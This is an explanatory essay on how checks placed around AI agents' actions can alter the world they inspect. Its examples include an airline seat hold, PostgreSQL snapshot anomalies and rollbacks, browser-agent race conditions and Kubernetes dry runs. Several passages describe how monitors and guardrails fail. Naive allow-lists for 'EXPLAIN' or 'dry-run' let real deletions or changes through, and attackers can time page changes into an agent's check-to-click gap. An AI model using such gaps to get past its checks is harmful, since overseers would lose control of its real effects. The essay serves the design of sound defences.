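# When the act of checking an AI agent's action itself changes the world

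## How a check can have effects of its own

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the surrounding software carries them out, such as sending an email, editing a file, running code or paying a bill. The model takes each action by making a *tool call*, a structured request to another program. Models make mistakes, and attackers can plant instructions in the material an agent reads, so developers put checks around tool calls. A *check* is any step meant to find out whether an agent's action is acceptable, either before, during or after the action. Some checks compare the proposed call with a written rule, some do a trial run of it, and some pause the agent until a person responds.

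A check is a computation that runs on a machine, sends requests to other machines and takes time. Many checks return an answer and change almost nothing, but now and then one alters the thing it was supposed to report on. Engineers met this problem in debuggers, databases and processors long before language models existed. With agents, the altered thing may be a customer's account or another company's server.

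### The last seat on the flight

Suppose a travel company runs a booking agent, and at 10:00 one seat remains on the flight a customer wants. The agent issues a tool call to book it. Because the agent has in the past announced bookings on full flights, a second program, the checker, must confirm that the seat is available before the booking goes through. The airline's public seat display lags by several minutes, so the checker instead requests a 15-minute hold, which the airline grants only if there is a seat.

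The airline grants the checker a hold on the seat, which reduces the count of available seats from one to zero. The checker reports that the seat is available. Three seconds later, the agent tries to book the seat in a separate session, without the hold's reference number, so the airline's system finds no available seats and rejects the request.

Every component has worked as designed. The checker's answer was correct when it came back from the airline, but it was wrong three seconds later because the checker had tested availability by placing a hold on the seat. When the agent tries again at 10:01, the checker requests a second hold, and the airline refuses because the first is still in force. Because of its own earlier hold, the checker now wrongly reports that the flight is full. The hold expires at 10:15 and the seat becomes available again, but another attempt would repeat the cycle.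 Anyone reading the logs would see that the check passed and the booking failed, and would probably assume another buyer had taken the seat.

The example is invented, but something similar has happened. In 2014, readers of the travel blog View from the Wing argued over a customer who had gone through American Airlines' booking steps to see which seats were free. Going through the steps took a seat out of inventory before the customer had paid or asked for a hold, and the airline treated the results as fictitious bookings. One reader said there were 45 in 41 hours. Attackers do the same thing on purpose to keep real buyers off a flight, a practice the security literature calls seat spinning.

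The airline's seat count is *external state*, meaning data or systems outside the agent's own process that others can see or depend on. The drop from one to zero is a *side effect*, a change that a step makes beyond returning an answer. The airline also learned from the hold request that somebody was about to buy, and that disclosure is a side effect too. The *commit* is the moment when provisional effects become final and visible, which here is when the airline issues a ticket. Before the commit, the company can perform a *rollback*: it releases the hold, which discards the provisional effects and leaves the recorded state as it was. After the commit, the company can only take a new action that offsets the old one, such as asking for a refund, which is called *compensation*. A rollback restores only the record, so a traveller who saw a full flight at 10:05 and bought a train ticket instead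 is still left with that ticket.

The company could have tried a *dry run*, a rehearsal that is meant to report the result of an action without carrying it out. Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run*, a guide for people who write command-line tools that agents use, describes a dry run as a promise to show exactly what the real run will do, "minus the side effects." A syntax-level dry run validates the input locally and makes no network calls, so it is fast and harmless, but it cannot catch a missing permission or a full flight. A state-level dry run queries the live system without changing it, as Terraform does when it compares a written plan for cloud infrastructure with what already exists. This gives more information, but it needs credentials and may run into rate limits, the caps a service places on requests. If the rehearsal uses up the quota, the real action may fail, which is the same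 problem as with the seat hold. Where a service offers no way to rehearse, the guide recommends that the tool mark that part of its output as unsimulated. Some platforms go further and require components to declare their side effects before they can take part in a dry run.

The company might also have used an *approval request*, a pause in which a person or program must accept or reject the proposed action. A person may need several minutes to answer. If the seat is on hold during that time, no one else can take it, and if it isn't, someone else might.

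### Safe, idempotent and read-only

Programs on the web exchange requests under a common standard, HTTP. Each request carries a method, such as GET or POST, that specifies what kind of operation the sender wants. Under HTTP, a method is *safe* if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the sender neither requests nor expects a change of state on the server. GET, which fetches a page or a record, is safe. So is HEAD, which fetches only the information about a page and is often used to test links.

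A method is *idempotent* if sending the same request several times is intended to have the same effect as sending it once. All safe methods are idempotent, but some idempotent methods are unsafe. DELETE, for example, removes a record the first time, and repeating the request changes nothing further. POST, the usual method for placing an order or a hold, is not guaranteed to be safe or idempotent. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, a client can repeat an idempotent request without knowing whether the first one got through, but repeating a POST may buy a second ticket.

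Both definitions cover only what the caller requests, so the server may do more. Most servers log every request, including safe ones, and a log can fill the disk and bring the server down. Following an advertisement sends a safe request, but the advertiser is commonly charged for it. Some web software has even put commands such as "delete" into ordinary links, so a program that visited every link to see whether it worked would delete the pages. The HTTP specification holds whoever built the links responsible, since the program requested only to read. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it is less useful for deciding whether a checker may follow a link, because the pages are deleted no matter who is responsible.

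The newest addition to the standard, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), keeps the same reservation. It defines a method for searches too long or too sensitive to put in a web address. It describes QUERY as safe "with regard to the target resource", but adds that the server may still create other resources, such as a temporary page that stores the result. It also warns server operators to keep sensitive parts of the query out of that page's address, since intermediaries are more likely to log addresses than contents. A checker that asks a read-only question about a named passenger may therefore leave behind a stored answer and a log entry. Reads can also cause problems in a database without creating anything, under some isolation levels (the settings that control how far the database hides unfinished work).

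"Read-only" describes a request, which may still change the system that receives it. Only someone who knows that system can tell whether the request changed anything.

### The gap between checking and acting

Simply reading the seat count would have avoided the hold, but another customer might then have taken the seat before the booking. The interval between checking a state and acting on it, during which the state may change, is the *check-to-use gap*. Security researchers call it "time of check to time of use" and have studied it since at least the 1990s in file systems, where an attacker swaps a file after a program has verified it but before the program opens it.

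Agents leave long gaps between tool calls, because the model has to read one tool's output and compose the next call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) started with the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They removed tasks built around planted instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then went through the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand to see whether an early call read something that a later call assumed had stayed the same. This happened in 56 of the 66 tasks. Those 56 tasks are vulnerable to a change between the two calls, but an attack or accident would not necessarily cause harm in all of them.

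Their most effective remedy was to fuse a check and the action that depends on it into a single tool, so that the model did no reasoning in between. Together with their two other defences, this cut the average gap between check and action from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. Identifying which pairs of calls to fuse was much harder. Their automatic detector, which used only the tools' descriptions, caught a quarter of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14 percent of those in the agent's plans.

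In the usual account of the gap between check and action, an outside party changes the state, such as an attacker, another customer or a background process. In the seat hold example, the check itself changes it. Shortening the gap wouldn't help in that case, because the airline would have refused the agent's request even if it had come a millisecond after the hold.

A hold is a standard way to close the gap between check and use, because it keeps others from changing the resource in the meantime. The checker's author used one to lock the seat against everyone else, but overlooked that the airline would treat the agent as another customer. Passing the hold's reference number to the agent would fix this, since the booking could then convert the hold into a ticket. The seat would still be unavailable to other customers for up to 15 minutes, even if the company decided not to buy it. A single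 request to "book this seat if it is free" has no gap and needs no hold, but it leaves no point between the check and the booking at which a person could refuse. Simply reading the seat's availability doesn't affect other customers, but the seat may be taken before the agent books it. The best option depends on how scarce seats are and how much the company wants a person to see the booking first.

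### Two older ideas

Concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side and share data, can contain errors that appear only when one process happens to reach the data before another. Attaching a debugger changes the timing, which might mask these synchronization errors. Gait (1985), in *A debugger for concurrent programs*, called this possibility the *probe effect*, and he made it the subject of *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs* (1986). In the examples he tried in 1985, with errors he had planted himself, the effect did not stop the debugger from locating them.

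A probe as small as one print statement can change a program's result. *A Formalization of Heisenbugs and Their Causes* (Sallinger, Weissenbacher and Zuleger, 2023) gives a program of a few lines that squares 10³⁰⁸. The result is too large for the program's 64-bit number format, so the programmer expects it to overflow to infinity, and the last line tests for this. On some processors the calculation takes place in 80-bit registers, where the result fits, so there is no overflow and the test fails. If the programmer adds a line that prints the number, the program must first write it to 64-bit memory, which causes the overflow, and the test passes. In another of the paper's examples, two processes take turns using a shared resource, and on some hardware they occasionally collide. Print statements in the right places happen to prevent the collision, so the bug appears when the programmer finishes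 the work and removes them.

Their formal definition covers all such cases. Let *I*(π) be the inputs of an execution π, and φ the condition that a correct execution must satisfy at the end. A system contains a "Heisenbug" if it has two executions π₁ and π₂ with *I*(π₁) = *I*(π₂), where π₁ violates φ and π₂ satisfies it. The two executions may come from different versions of the program, one with the probe and one without. The booking agent fits this definition because, with the same customer, the same flight and one free seat, the booking succeeds without the checker and fails with it.

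The probe effect names the trouble. A requirement that would exclude it comes from the theory of *monitors*, programs (or people) that observe an agent's behaviour and may raise an alarm or stop it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, model a monitor as a machine that stands between a program and the world. It reads the sequence of actions σ that the program attempts and puts out a sequence σ′, which is all that outsiders see. Their most powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton of the title, can halt the program, suppress single actions or insert new ones. Let *P* be the policy, so that *P*(σ) means that σ is acceptable. A good monitor then has to meet two conditions:

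- *Soundness*: whatever the program attempts, the output is acceptable. *P*(σ′) always holds.
- *Transparency*: if the program's own sequence was acceptable, the monitor preserves its meaning. If *P*(σ), then σ′ ≅ σ, where ≅ stands for "equivalent in effect".

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound, though useless. Transparency is harder, and it depends on what counts as equivalent. In some systems, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once, so a monitor may drop the second closing. Sometimes delay alone breaks equivalence. For interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue, Ligatti and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, under which the monitor must let each acceptable action through before it examines the next. Agents are interactive programs in this sense, since a model usually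 chooses its next call based on the last result.

In these terms, the seat checker is a monitor that inserts an action. The agent attempts "book", and the airline receives "hold, book". The two sequences are equivalent for practical purposes when forty seats are empty, but not when only one is left. A tester who tried the checker on a flight with many empty seats would find it transparent. Whoever applies the theory has to choose the equivalence relation, so they need to know in advance that holding the last seat is different from holding any other.

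### Where the effects land

A check can affect the system the agent acts on, third parties, the agent, the checker, or the human approver. The cases, which range from databases to safety tests, differ in which of these the check affects.

The system acted on is the airline's inventory, which the hold reduced by one seat. Third parties are people and organizations that had no part in the task, such as the traveller on the train. They are the easiest to overlook because a failed booking produces an error message for the company, while the traveller never learns why the flight looked full.

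A check affects the agent when it changes what the agent can do or what information it has. The refusal at 10:00 may lead the agent to book a more expensive flight. A refusal can also reveal something about the rule behind it. If a check rejects a purchase at 500 dollars and approves one at 499, it has revealed the spending limit to the agent, even if nobody meant to disclose it.

A checker can damage its own later answers, as this one did at 10:01 when it encountered a hold it had placed itself. It can also use up its request quota or be compromised by what it inspects. Ligatti and colleagues note that their guarantees fail if the untrusted program corrupts the monitor's code or data.

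A check affects the human approver mostly by taking up their attention. If the check places a 15-minute hold on a booking, the approver has to decide before the hold expires and may read the request less carefully as a result. If the booking then fails and the agent retries, the approver gets the same request again and may well answer it faster the second time.

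## A read-only query that makes a database inconsistent

The seat checker caused trouble by writing a hold into the airline's records, but a checker that only reads can cause trouble too. *A Read-Only Transaction Anomaly Under Snapshot Isolation* (Fekete, O'Neil and O'Neil, 2004) gives an example in which two programs change a pair of bank accounts and leave correct balances. If a third program reads the balances at the wrong moment, no order of running the three programs one at a time could produce both the balances it read and the final balances.

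### Transactions and snapshots

A database stores records, usually as rows in tables, and lets many users read and change them at the same time. Users group related steps into a *transaction*, whose steps take effect together or not at all. For example, a transfer between two accounts subtracts money from one row and adds it to another, and putting both steps in a transaction prevents a crash from leaving only the subtraction in place.

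Transactions also need protection from one another. The simplest way to provide it is to run them one at a time, but that would be slow. Databases instead mix the steps of many transactions and try to produce an outcome that one-at-a-time execution could have produced. An execution is *serializable* if its effects are equivalent to running the same transactions one at a time in some order, which can differ from the order in which they started or finished. This greatly simplifies programming because, as Ports and Grittner (2012) explain in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, a transaction that does the right thing when it runs alone will also do the right thing in any mix.

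Databases traditionally do this by making each transaction lock everything it reads or writes until it commits. A transaction that changes a row must then wait for any others that are reading it. Many databases instead offer *snapshot isolation*, where each transaction works from a private snapshot of the data that others had committed before its first read. Readers and writers don't block each other, but if two overlapping transactions try to change the same row, only one succeeds.

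Snapshot isolation is weaker than serializability. For example, a hospital requires at least one doctor on call at all times, and Alice and Bob are both on call. Two transactions start together, one to remove Alice from the list and the other to remove Bob. Each finds two doctors on call in its snapshot, so each removes one. The database accepts both changes because they affect different rows, and nobody is left on call. If the transactions had run one after the other, the second would have found only one doctor on call and made no change.

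PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, is even less strict unless the user chooses a stricter isolation level. According to its *Transaction Isolation* manual page, the default level takes a new snapshot for every query, so two successive reads in one transaction can return different data.

### Two accounts and a report

In the example by Fekete and his co-authors, a customer has two accounts, X and Y, both at 0. The bank allows an overdraft on one account, but charges a penalty of 1 if a withdrawal takes the combined balance below zero. There are three transactions, which I will call Deposit, Withdrawal and Report, and under snapshot isolation they can run like this:

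1. Withdrawal begins. Its snapshot contains X = 0 and Y = 0.
2. Deposit adds 20 to Y and commits.
3. Report begins, reads X = 0 and Y = 20, prints both and commits.
4. Withdrawal takes 10 from X. In its old snapshot the combined balance falls to −10, so it charges the penalty, writes X = −11 and commits.

Without Report, the execution is serializable. The final balances are X = −11 and Y = 20, which is what the bank would have if Withdrawal had run before Deposit. The customer may be annoyed because the deposit committed first, but serializability only requires the execution to be equivalent to some serial order.

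With Report included, there are six possible orders.

| Order | Report prints (X, Y) | Final balances (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit, Withdrawal, Report | −10, 20 | −10, 20 |
| Deposit, Report, Withdrawal | 0, 20 | −10, 20 |
| Report, Deposit, Withdrawal | 0, 0 | −10, 20 |
| Withdrawal, Deposit, Report | −11, 20 | −11, 20 |
| Withdrawal, Report, Deposit | −11, 0 | −11, 20 |
| Report, Withdrawal, Deposit | 0, 0 | −11, 20 |
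| *Actual run* | 0, 20 | −11, 20 |

No order matches the actual run, because the printed balances require the deposit to come before the withdrawal, while the penalty requires the withdrawal to come first. In *What Fekete’s Anomaly Can Teach Us About Isolation* (2025), the engineer Marc Brooker recalls finding the case "spooky" when he first read about it.

Report did not change any stored value, and the accounts end at −11 and 20 with or without it. The inconsistency is between those balances and the printed report, which someone may already have acted on. Suppose an agent has started the withdrawal, and a checker reads the balances to make sure there will be no penalty. The checker finds 20 in Y and approves. The bank still charges the penalty, even though the checker read the latest committed balances.

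Ports and Grittner give a bookkeeping version. A shop tags each receipt with the number of the current batch. One clerk's program reads the batch number, but before it files a receipt under that number, another program closes the batch. A report then prints the closed batch's total. The first program files its receipt in that batch after the report is printed, so the printed total omits it. If nobody had printed the report, the late receipt would have caused no problem, because it could have been treated as filed before the batch closed.

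### How a reader can abort a writer

*Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (Cahill, Röhm and Fekete, 2008) proposed a remedy that keeps the snapshots and adds a check for conflicts. Ports and Grittner built it into PostgreSQL. Grittner worked for the Wisconsin court system, where silent corruption might affect the record of an arrest warrant. Over 20 programmers there were writing new queries against hundreds of tables, so working out by hand which pairs of queries could interfere was not feasible.

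In the theory, transactions are points in a diagram, and an arrow runs from A to B whenever A must come before B in any order that explains the results. If the arrows form a loop, no such order exists. The most important kind of arrow, called an *rw-antidependency*, arises when A reads an old version of a row that B, running at the same time, replaces. What A read does not include B's change, so A must come before B.

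The bank example contains two of these arrows. Report read the old value of X, which Withdrawal replaced, and Withdrawal read the old value of Y, which Deposit replaced:

Report → Withdrawal → Deposit

Report also read the 20 that Deposit had written, so Deposit must come before Report, and this ordinary dependency closes the loop.

Searching the whole diagram for loops takes memory and time. Fekete and other colleagues had proved that every loop contains two consecutive antidependencies, A → B → C, in which C commits before anything else in the loop. PostgreSQL therefore looks only for this pattern, known as a *dangerous structure*. Ports and Grittner refined the rule for cases where A only reads. The pattern can then be harmful only if C committed before A took its snapshot. In the bank example, Deposit (C) committed at step 2, before Report (A) began at step 3.

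To find the arrows, PostgreSQL marks the data each serializable transaction reads. These marks don't make other transactions wait, but they have to remain after the reading transaction ends, because the conflicting write may come later, as it does here. Even a read-only transaction therefore leaves marks in the database's memory.

Without Report there is only one antidependency, from Withdrawal to Deposit, and PostgreSQL lets both transactions commit. Report adds a second, from Report to Withdrawal, so PostgreSQL has to abort a transaction. It aborts the middle one, Withdrawal, if it can, because Deposit has already committed and a retried Withdrawal will start from a snapshot that includes Deposit's changes. So when Withdrawal tries to write X = −11, PostgreSQL rejects it. The bank's program tries again, reads 20 in Y, charges no penalty and leaves X at −10, so the customer has 1 more than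 if Report had not run.

According to the PostgreSQL manual, applications must be ready for this and retry the whole transaction from the beginning. For an ordinary program, that means running the same code again. For an agent, it is less obvious where the beginning is. If the agent decided on the withdrawal using balances it read in an earlier step, resending only the withdrawal repeats the stale decision.

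If Withdrawal commits after Report takes its snapshot but before Report reads X, PostgreSQL can only abort Report, the read-only transaction, because both of the others are already final. Data from a serializable transaction are thus provisional until it commits, even if it only reads. A checker that returns "approved" before its transaction commits may have based that approval on figures that fit no serial order.

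The pattern also produces false alarms, because A → B → C isn't always part of a loop. A more exact method exists, but Ports and Grittner rejected it, partly to save memory and partly because some dependencies run outside the database. For example, a user might look up the current batch number in one transaction and list the previous batch's receipts in another. Only the user's memory connects the two, so an exact search for loops would miss the connection, but checking for the pattern still catches the late receipt. Similarly, an agent reads with one tool call and acts with another, and the link between them exists only in the model's context.

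Sending the checker's queries to a replica, a second copy of the database that is updated from the first, prevents the aborts, but the checker can still read the same impossible pair of balances. The main database has no record of the reads, so nothing detects the conflict or aborts a transaction because of it. For that reason, the 2012 version of PostgreSQL did not allow serializable transactions on replicas.

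### Waiting for a safe snapshot

A read-only transaction running on a safe snapshot can neither cause other transactions to abort nor be aborted itself. Ports and Grittner call a snapshot *safe* if no overlapping transaction that writes can commit with an antidependency to a transaction that committed before the snapshot. PostgreSQL usually has to wait for the overlapping transactions to finish before it can determine whether a snapshot is safe, because they may still run into conflicts.

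A user can ask for this wait by declaring a read-only transaction *deferrable*. PostgreSQL takes a snapshot and delays the transaction's first query until the overlapping writers finish. If one of them made the snapshot unsafe, PostgreSQL takes a new one and waits again. In the bank example, the first snapshot for a deferrable Report would be unsafe, so PostgreSQL would take another after Withdrawal had committed, and Report would print −11 and 20. The customer would pay the penalty, just as if Report had never run.

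In 1,200 trials under a heavy load, the median wait was 1.98 seconds. Nine in ten transactions had a safe snapshot within 6 seconds and all had one within 20, though in theory the wait has no upper limit. That is acceptable for a backup or a monthly report, but it may be useless for checking an action already under way. If the agent has opened Withdrawal and won't commit it until the checker answers, Withdrawal and a deferrable checker will wait for each other. PostgreSQL can't resolve this as it would an ordinary deadlock, because one of the two waits is in the agent's software.

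PostgreSQL's new method of ensuring serializability generally added modest overhead. On a small test designed to provoke conflicts, tracking reads used 10 to 20 percent more processor time. A simulated in-memory order-processing system ran 5 percent slower than under plain snapshot isolation, and a larger one limited by its disks showed no measurable difference. On a simulated auction site, PostgreSQL handled 435 requests per second under snapshot isolation, 422 under the new method and 208 under traditional locking. It had to abort 0.004 percent of transactions under snapshot isolation, 0.03 percent under the new method and 0.76 percent under locking.

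These figures come from transactions that finish quickly. PostgreSQL must keep the marks on what a transaction has read until every overlapping transaction finishes, so one long transaction can prevent it from removing the marks left by thousands of others. When space runs short, PostgreSQL merges the marks into coarser ones, which makes false alarms more frequent. A checker that keeps a serializable transaction open while a person considers an approval could therefore make other transactions fail more often.

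### Rehearsing a change and rolling it back

A transaction also seems ideal for a dry run: begin, run the change, inspect the result, roll back. The database applies its real rules to real data, and the rollback discards the changed rows. PostgreSQL's developers recommend this for one command.

That command is EXPLAIN, which displays the plan PostgreSQL would use to carry out a statement, with an estimate of the cost. It runs the statement only when given the ANALYZE option, so that it can report actual times. According to PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* page, the command throws away any rows a query would return, but "other side effects of the statement will happen as usual." EXPLAIN ANALYZE on a DELETE therefore deletes the rows. A guardrail that allows every command starting with EXPLAIN, on the assumption that they are all harmless, would allow this deletion. The page advises users to wrap such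 a command in a transaction and roll it back.

The rollback undoes the deletion, but not every change. A *sequence* is a counter from which a database takes unique numbers, for instance for invoices. PostgreSQL never takes a number back, because every transaction would then have to wait to see whether an earlier one was rolled back. If an agent rehearses creating an invoice and rolls it back, the real invoice gets the next number. Usually this leaves only a gap, though an auditor may ask about it. Resetting the counter in a rehearsal is worse, because the reset is permanent. According to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* page, other transactions can use the new value at once, and a rollback does not restore the old one.

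Numbers issued during an unfinished rehearsal can also mislead people outside the database. If the server crashes before the transaction commits, the counter may return to its old value and issue the same number again. This does no harm inside the database, because the rest of the transaction was lost too. But if the checker had already emailed the number to a customer, two customers may end up with the same one.

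A rehearsal locks every row it changes until its transaction ends. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, these locks don't affect readers, but they block anyone else who wants to change or lock those rows. If an agent rehearses a price change on 40,000 products and a manager takes ten minutes to inspect the result, nobody else can change any of those rows for those ten minutes, which is the same problem as the seat hold on a larger scale.

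One kind of lock, the *advisory lock*, may remain after a rollback. It protects whatever the application's programmers decide it protects, such as the right to run the nightly payroll. A program can take one for its whole session, and a lock taken this way during a transaction "will still be held following the rollback," according to a passage of the manual quoted in Tessl's guide to these locks. The PostgreSQL developer Bruce Momjian mentions the same exception in Postgres Pro's *Move description of general lock behaviour* (2020), an archived mailing-list thread. A checker that reuses one connection for many rehearsals could therefore block the payroll long after its own transaction has been rolled back.

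A rehearsal can also call outside services. Many databases have triggers, which run a function whenever a row changes, and some of those functions contact other programs. If inserting an order makes a function send a confirmation email, rehearsing the insert sends one too. The rollback removes the order from the table, but the customer still has the email. Some services offer their own server-side rehearsals, but those can have the same problem.

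Information also survives a rollback. When a program rolls back part of a transaction to a named point and continues from there, PostgreSQL discards the writes made since that point but keeps the marks on what the program read because, as Ports and Grittner explain, the program may already have reported the data to a user. An agent that inspects a rehearsed change likewise keeps what it learned, even if the change is rolled back.

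Even if a rehearsal leaves nothing behind, the real run can turn out differently. PostgreSQL runs some conflict checks only at commit, which a rehearsal never reaches. Other users may also change the data between the rollback and the real run, so the check-to-use gap remains.

PostgreSQL's stricter procedure, two-phase commit, closes this gap. A program runs the change, inspects it, and then *prepares* the transaction. PostgreSQL runs the necessary checks, stores the transaction on disk, and guarantees that a later commit will succeed, even after a crash. The program can then wait for approval before committing or rolling back the same change it inspected. But the transaction keeps its locks during the wait, and since PostgreSQL can no longer abort it, PostgreSQL must resolve any conflict by aborting another transaction. That other transaction will probably fail again on each retry until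 the approver decides.

### Agents that check without isolation

Most of an agent's tools offer none of this. A calendar, a messaging service and a shop each answer one request at a time, with no snapshot shared between requests and no warning when a later request depends on an outdated answer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 and found only two devoted to the gap between check and use. Rashidi traces these races to a broader habit of checking an authorization once and never rechecking it, which also affects tools that their maker changes after a user has approved their description at installation.

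In one of the two studies, Lilienthal and Hong fused pairs of tools and also tried rewriting the user's request so that the agent would plan more carefully. They gave an assistant model the request and the list of tools, and told it to remove "check first, then act" wordings or to ask for another check just before acting. The number of vulnerable plans for their 66 tasks fell from 55 to 53. No safe task became vulnerable, but the tasks were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools even after rewording.

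Their other defence was the automatic detector that missed most of the vulnerable sequences. GPT-4o had labelled in advance every ordered pair of tools that could form a check and a dependent use, and the detector stopped the agent before it completed such a pair. On the agent's own plans, the detector scored only 0.57 at telling vulnerable sequences from safe ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

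With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 percent to 8 percent. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, too few to support a strong conclusion. The paper also doesn't explain why only 12 percent of executed runs were vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans were. The evidence that fusing tools shortens the gap is more solid, but a fused tool is not atomic in the database sense, because it still sends two requests, one right after the other, and another user's request can arrive between them.

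The later study, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looks at agents that operate a web browser, where the gap between looking and acting occurs within a single step. The agent captures the page, the model takes several seconds to choose an action, and the click lands on whatever is there by then. On the Forbes home page, for instance, an advertisement can load over the spot the agent meant to click. The paper defines the fault as a change in the action's target. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. If the agent looked at state *s*₁ and the action reaches state *s*₂, the fault occurs when Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂).

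The tests covered ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five tasks on real websites. They used three kinds of change: elements that move or get covered, such as a rotating advertisement; values that change, such as a ticket that goes from 500 to 700 dollars when the user's limit is 600; and things that expire, such as a one-time password. All ten agents failed every case involving changed values or expiry. Three withstood the moving elements because they address a button by its identity in the page's code, so a click on a vanished button fails instead of hitting something else. An agent that clicks on screen coordinates lacks this protection, even if it reads the page's code to decide where to click.

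Some of these failures are more serious than others. Buying a ticket above the limit costs money. But in two of the five real tasks, the agent had to report a share price or the price of Bitcoin and failed if the price had changed by the time it answered, which would often happen to a careful human too.

Warning the agent in its instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference, but checking for changes right before each action worked. A script in the browser records every relevant change to the page while the model is computing its next action, and if there are any, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this check to one of the agents, OpenAI's sample application, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent had failed in every case without the check, but it failed in none once the check was added. The check added less than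 0.05 seconds per step.

About 0.13 seconds remain between the check and the click. An attacker who wants to change the page in that gap has to guess when the model will finish thinking. If the thinking time is equally likely to be anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, and the gap lasts *w* seconds, the best possible guess succeeds with probability *w*/(*b* − *a*). Thinking took between 10 and 15 seconds here, which gives 0.13/5, or 2.6 percent. In real attempts, the attack worked twice in 1,000 tries with a fixed guess and three times in 1,000 tries with random guesses.

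However, an agent can avoid failures without completing its tasks. The agent rightly passes when it cancels a purchase at 700 dollars. But it would also cancel a harmless click because an advertisement elsewhere on the page had changed, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such needless interruptions will occur on busy sites. When a one-time password has expired, cancelling the submission does not log the user in. In the terms Ligatti and colleagues use for monitors, the check is close to sound but not transparent. It also examines only the page in the browser, so the script cannot detect that the last ticket is gone if the page has not updated yet.

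### What an atomic check would need

Jiang and colleagues suggest two additions to web browsers. The first briefly freezes part of a page so that nothing in it can move, change or disappear until the agent has clicked. The second lets the agent attach a precondition to its action, such as the identity and position of the button, and the browser carries out the action only if the precondition still holds. Otherwise, the agent gets an error with an instruction to look again.

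Both would close the remaining 0.13-second gap, but only in the browser, and the price and stock are on the shop's server. An auction continues even if the page showing it is frozen. For those values, the shop has to accept the condition along with the order. Stock exchanges have long done this with limit orders, which buy a share only at or below a stated price. HTTP has a more general method, in which the server labels each version of a record, the client sends the label back with its change, and the server refuses the change if the record has a newer label. This works only where a service supports it, and it covers one record at a time. If the label changes whenever anything in the record does, the server will also refuse changes because of details that don't matter to the client.

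A database can do better because it tracks everything a transaction reads. An airline has no record that the agent chose its flight because a hotel on another site had a room. To make the two purchases conditional on each other, each company would have to guarantee that its part will go through and then wait, as PostgreSQL does with a prepared transaction. In practice, the hotel would hold the room and the airline would hold the seat. Some agent runtimes try to provide part of this guarantee from outside the companies' systems, by delaying effects until the checks have passed.

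If a service accepts conditions, a person can still make the final decision, but has to make it earlier. The person approves "buy this ticket if it costs at most 600 dollars" instead of a ticket that cost 500 a minute ago, and the airline checks the price at the moment of sale. The condition can't cover the person's other objections, such as doubt that the trip is necessary, so the person has to raise those before the agent sends the order.

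## Kubernetes dry runs that pass through live services

Some services can rehearse a change themselves, so the caller doesn't have to make it in a transaction and roll it back. One of the more thorough rehearsals is in Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Users describe what they want, such as three running copies of a web shop, in a record called an *object*. Kubernetes stores the object, then starts and stops programs until the cluster matches it.

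### The path of one request

Suppose an agent wants to add the web shop to a company's cluster and has to rehearse the change first. It runs kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line program, with the option `--dry-run=server`. An ordinary request, as Polencic (2025) explains in *Understanding the Kubernetes API*, goes through authentication, authorization and admission before Kubernetes stores anything. The rehearsal takes the same route:

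1. kubectl downloads the cluster's schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types, and checks the agent's file against it. Polencic notes that this catches misspelled fields before the request reaches the network.
2. The API server, the program that receives every request to the cluster, authenticates the sender, which means establishing who it is.
3. The API server checks that the sender has permission to create this kind of object.
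4. *Admission controllers* examine the object. Some are part of Kubernetes, and others are *webhooks*, separate web services that the API server contacts over the network. Those that can alter the object go first, for example to fill in a default memory limit.
5. The API server validates the altered object, and a second round of controllers and webhooks accepts or rejects it.
6. For a real request, the API server writes the object to the cluster's database. For a dry run, it skips the write and returns the object it would have stored.

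Skipping the write prevents most of the consequences, because Kubernetes starts programs only for objects in the database. But steps 1 to 5 have already happened on the live cluster by then.

Step 3 also makes it hard to limit a checker's powers. According to the Kubernetes API documentation, rehearsals and real requests require the same authorization, so a company can't let a checker rehearse a change without also letting it make the change. The two requests differ only in a parameter. A request whose web address ends in `?dryRun=All` is a rehearsal, but one ending in plain `?dryRun` makes the change, as does a command with `--dry-run=none`. A guardrail that allows any command containing "dry-run" would therefore allow some real changes, just as one that allows every EXPLAIN would allow a deletion.

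### Why the rehearsal calls live webhooks

Before Kubernetes had this feature, kubectl could only rehearse a change on the user's own machine. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* lists what that left out. The server fills in defaults the user may not expect, merges lists in an order that is hard to predict, and enforces some naming rules that exist nowhere else. Webhooks may then overwrite fields or reject the object. For example, a company might run a webhook that rejects any program without a named owner. That rule exists only in the webhook's code, so the API server has to call the webhook to check whether it would reject the web shop.

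*KEP-576* (2018), the Kubernetes enhancement proposal that introduced server-side dry runs, names several built-in controllers that can have side effects when they check a request. One enforces quotas and deducts each request from what a team has left. If it treated a dry run like any other request, a team with five processors left would have only one after a dry run of a program that needs four, and the real request would fail. Another controller limits how many event records the cluster accepts in a given time, so dry runs could use up the allowance. A third creates a namespace, a named compartment of the cluster, whenever a request refers to one that doesn't exist yet. A typo in a dry run would then leave an empty namespace with the misspelled name.

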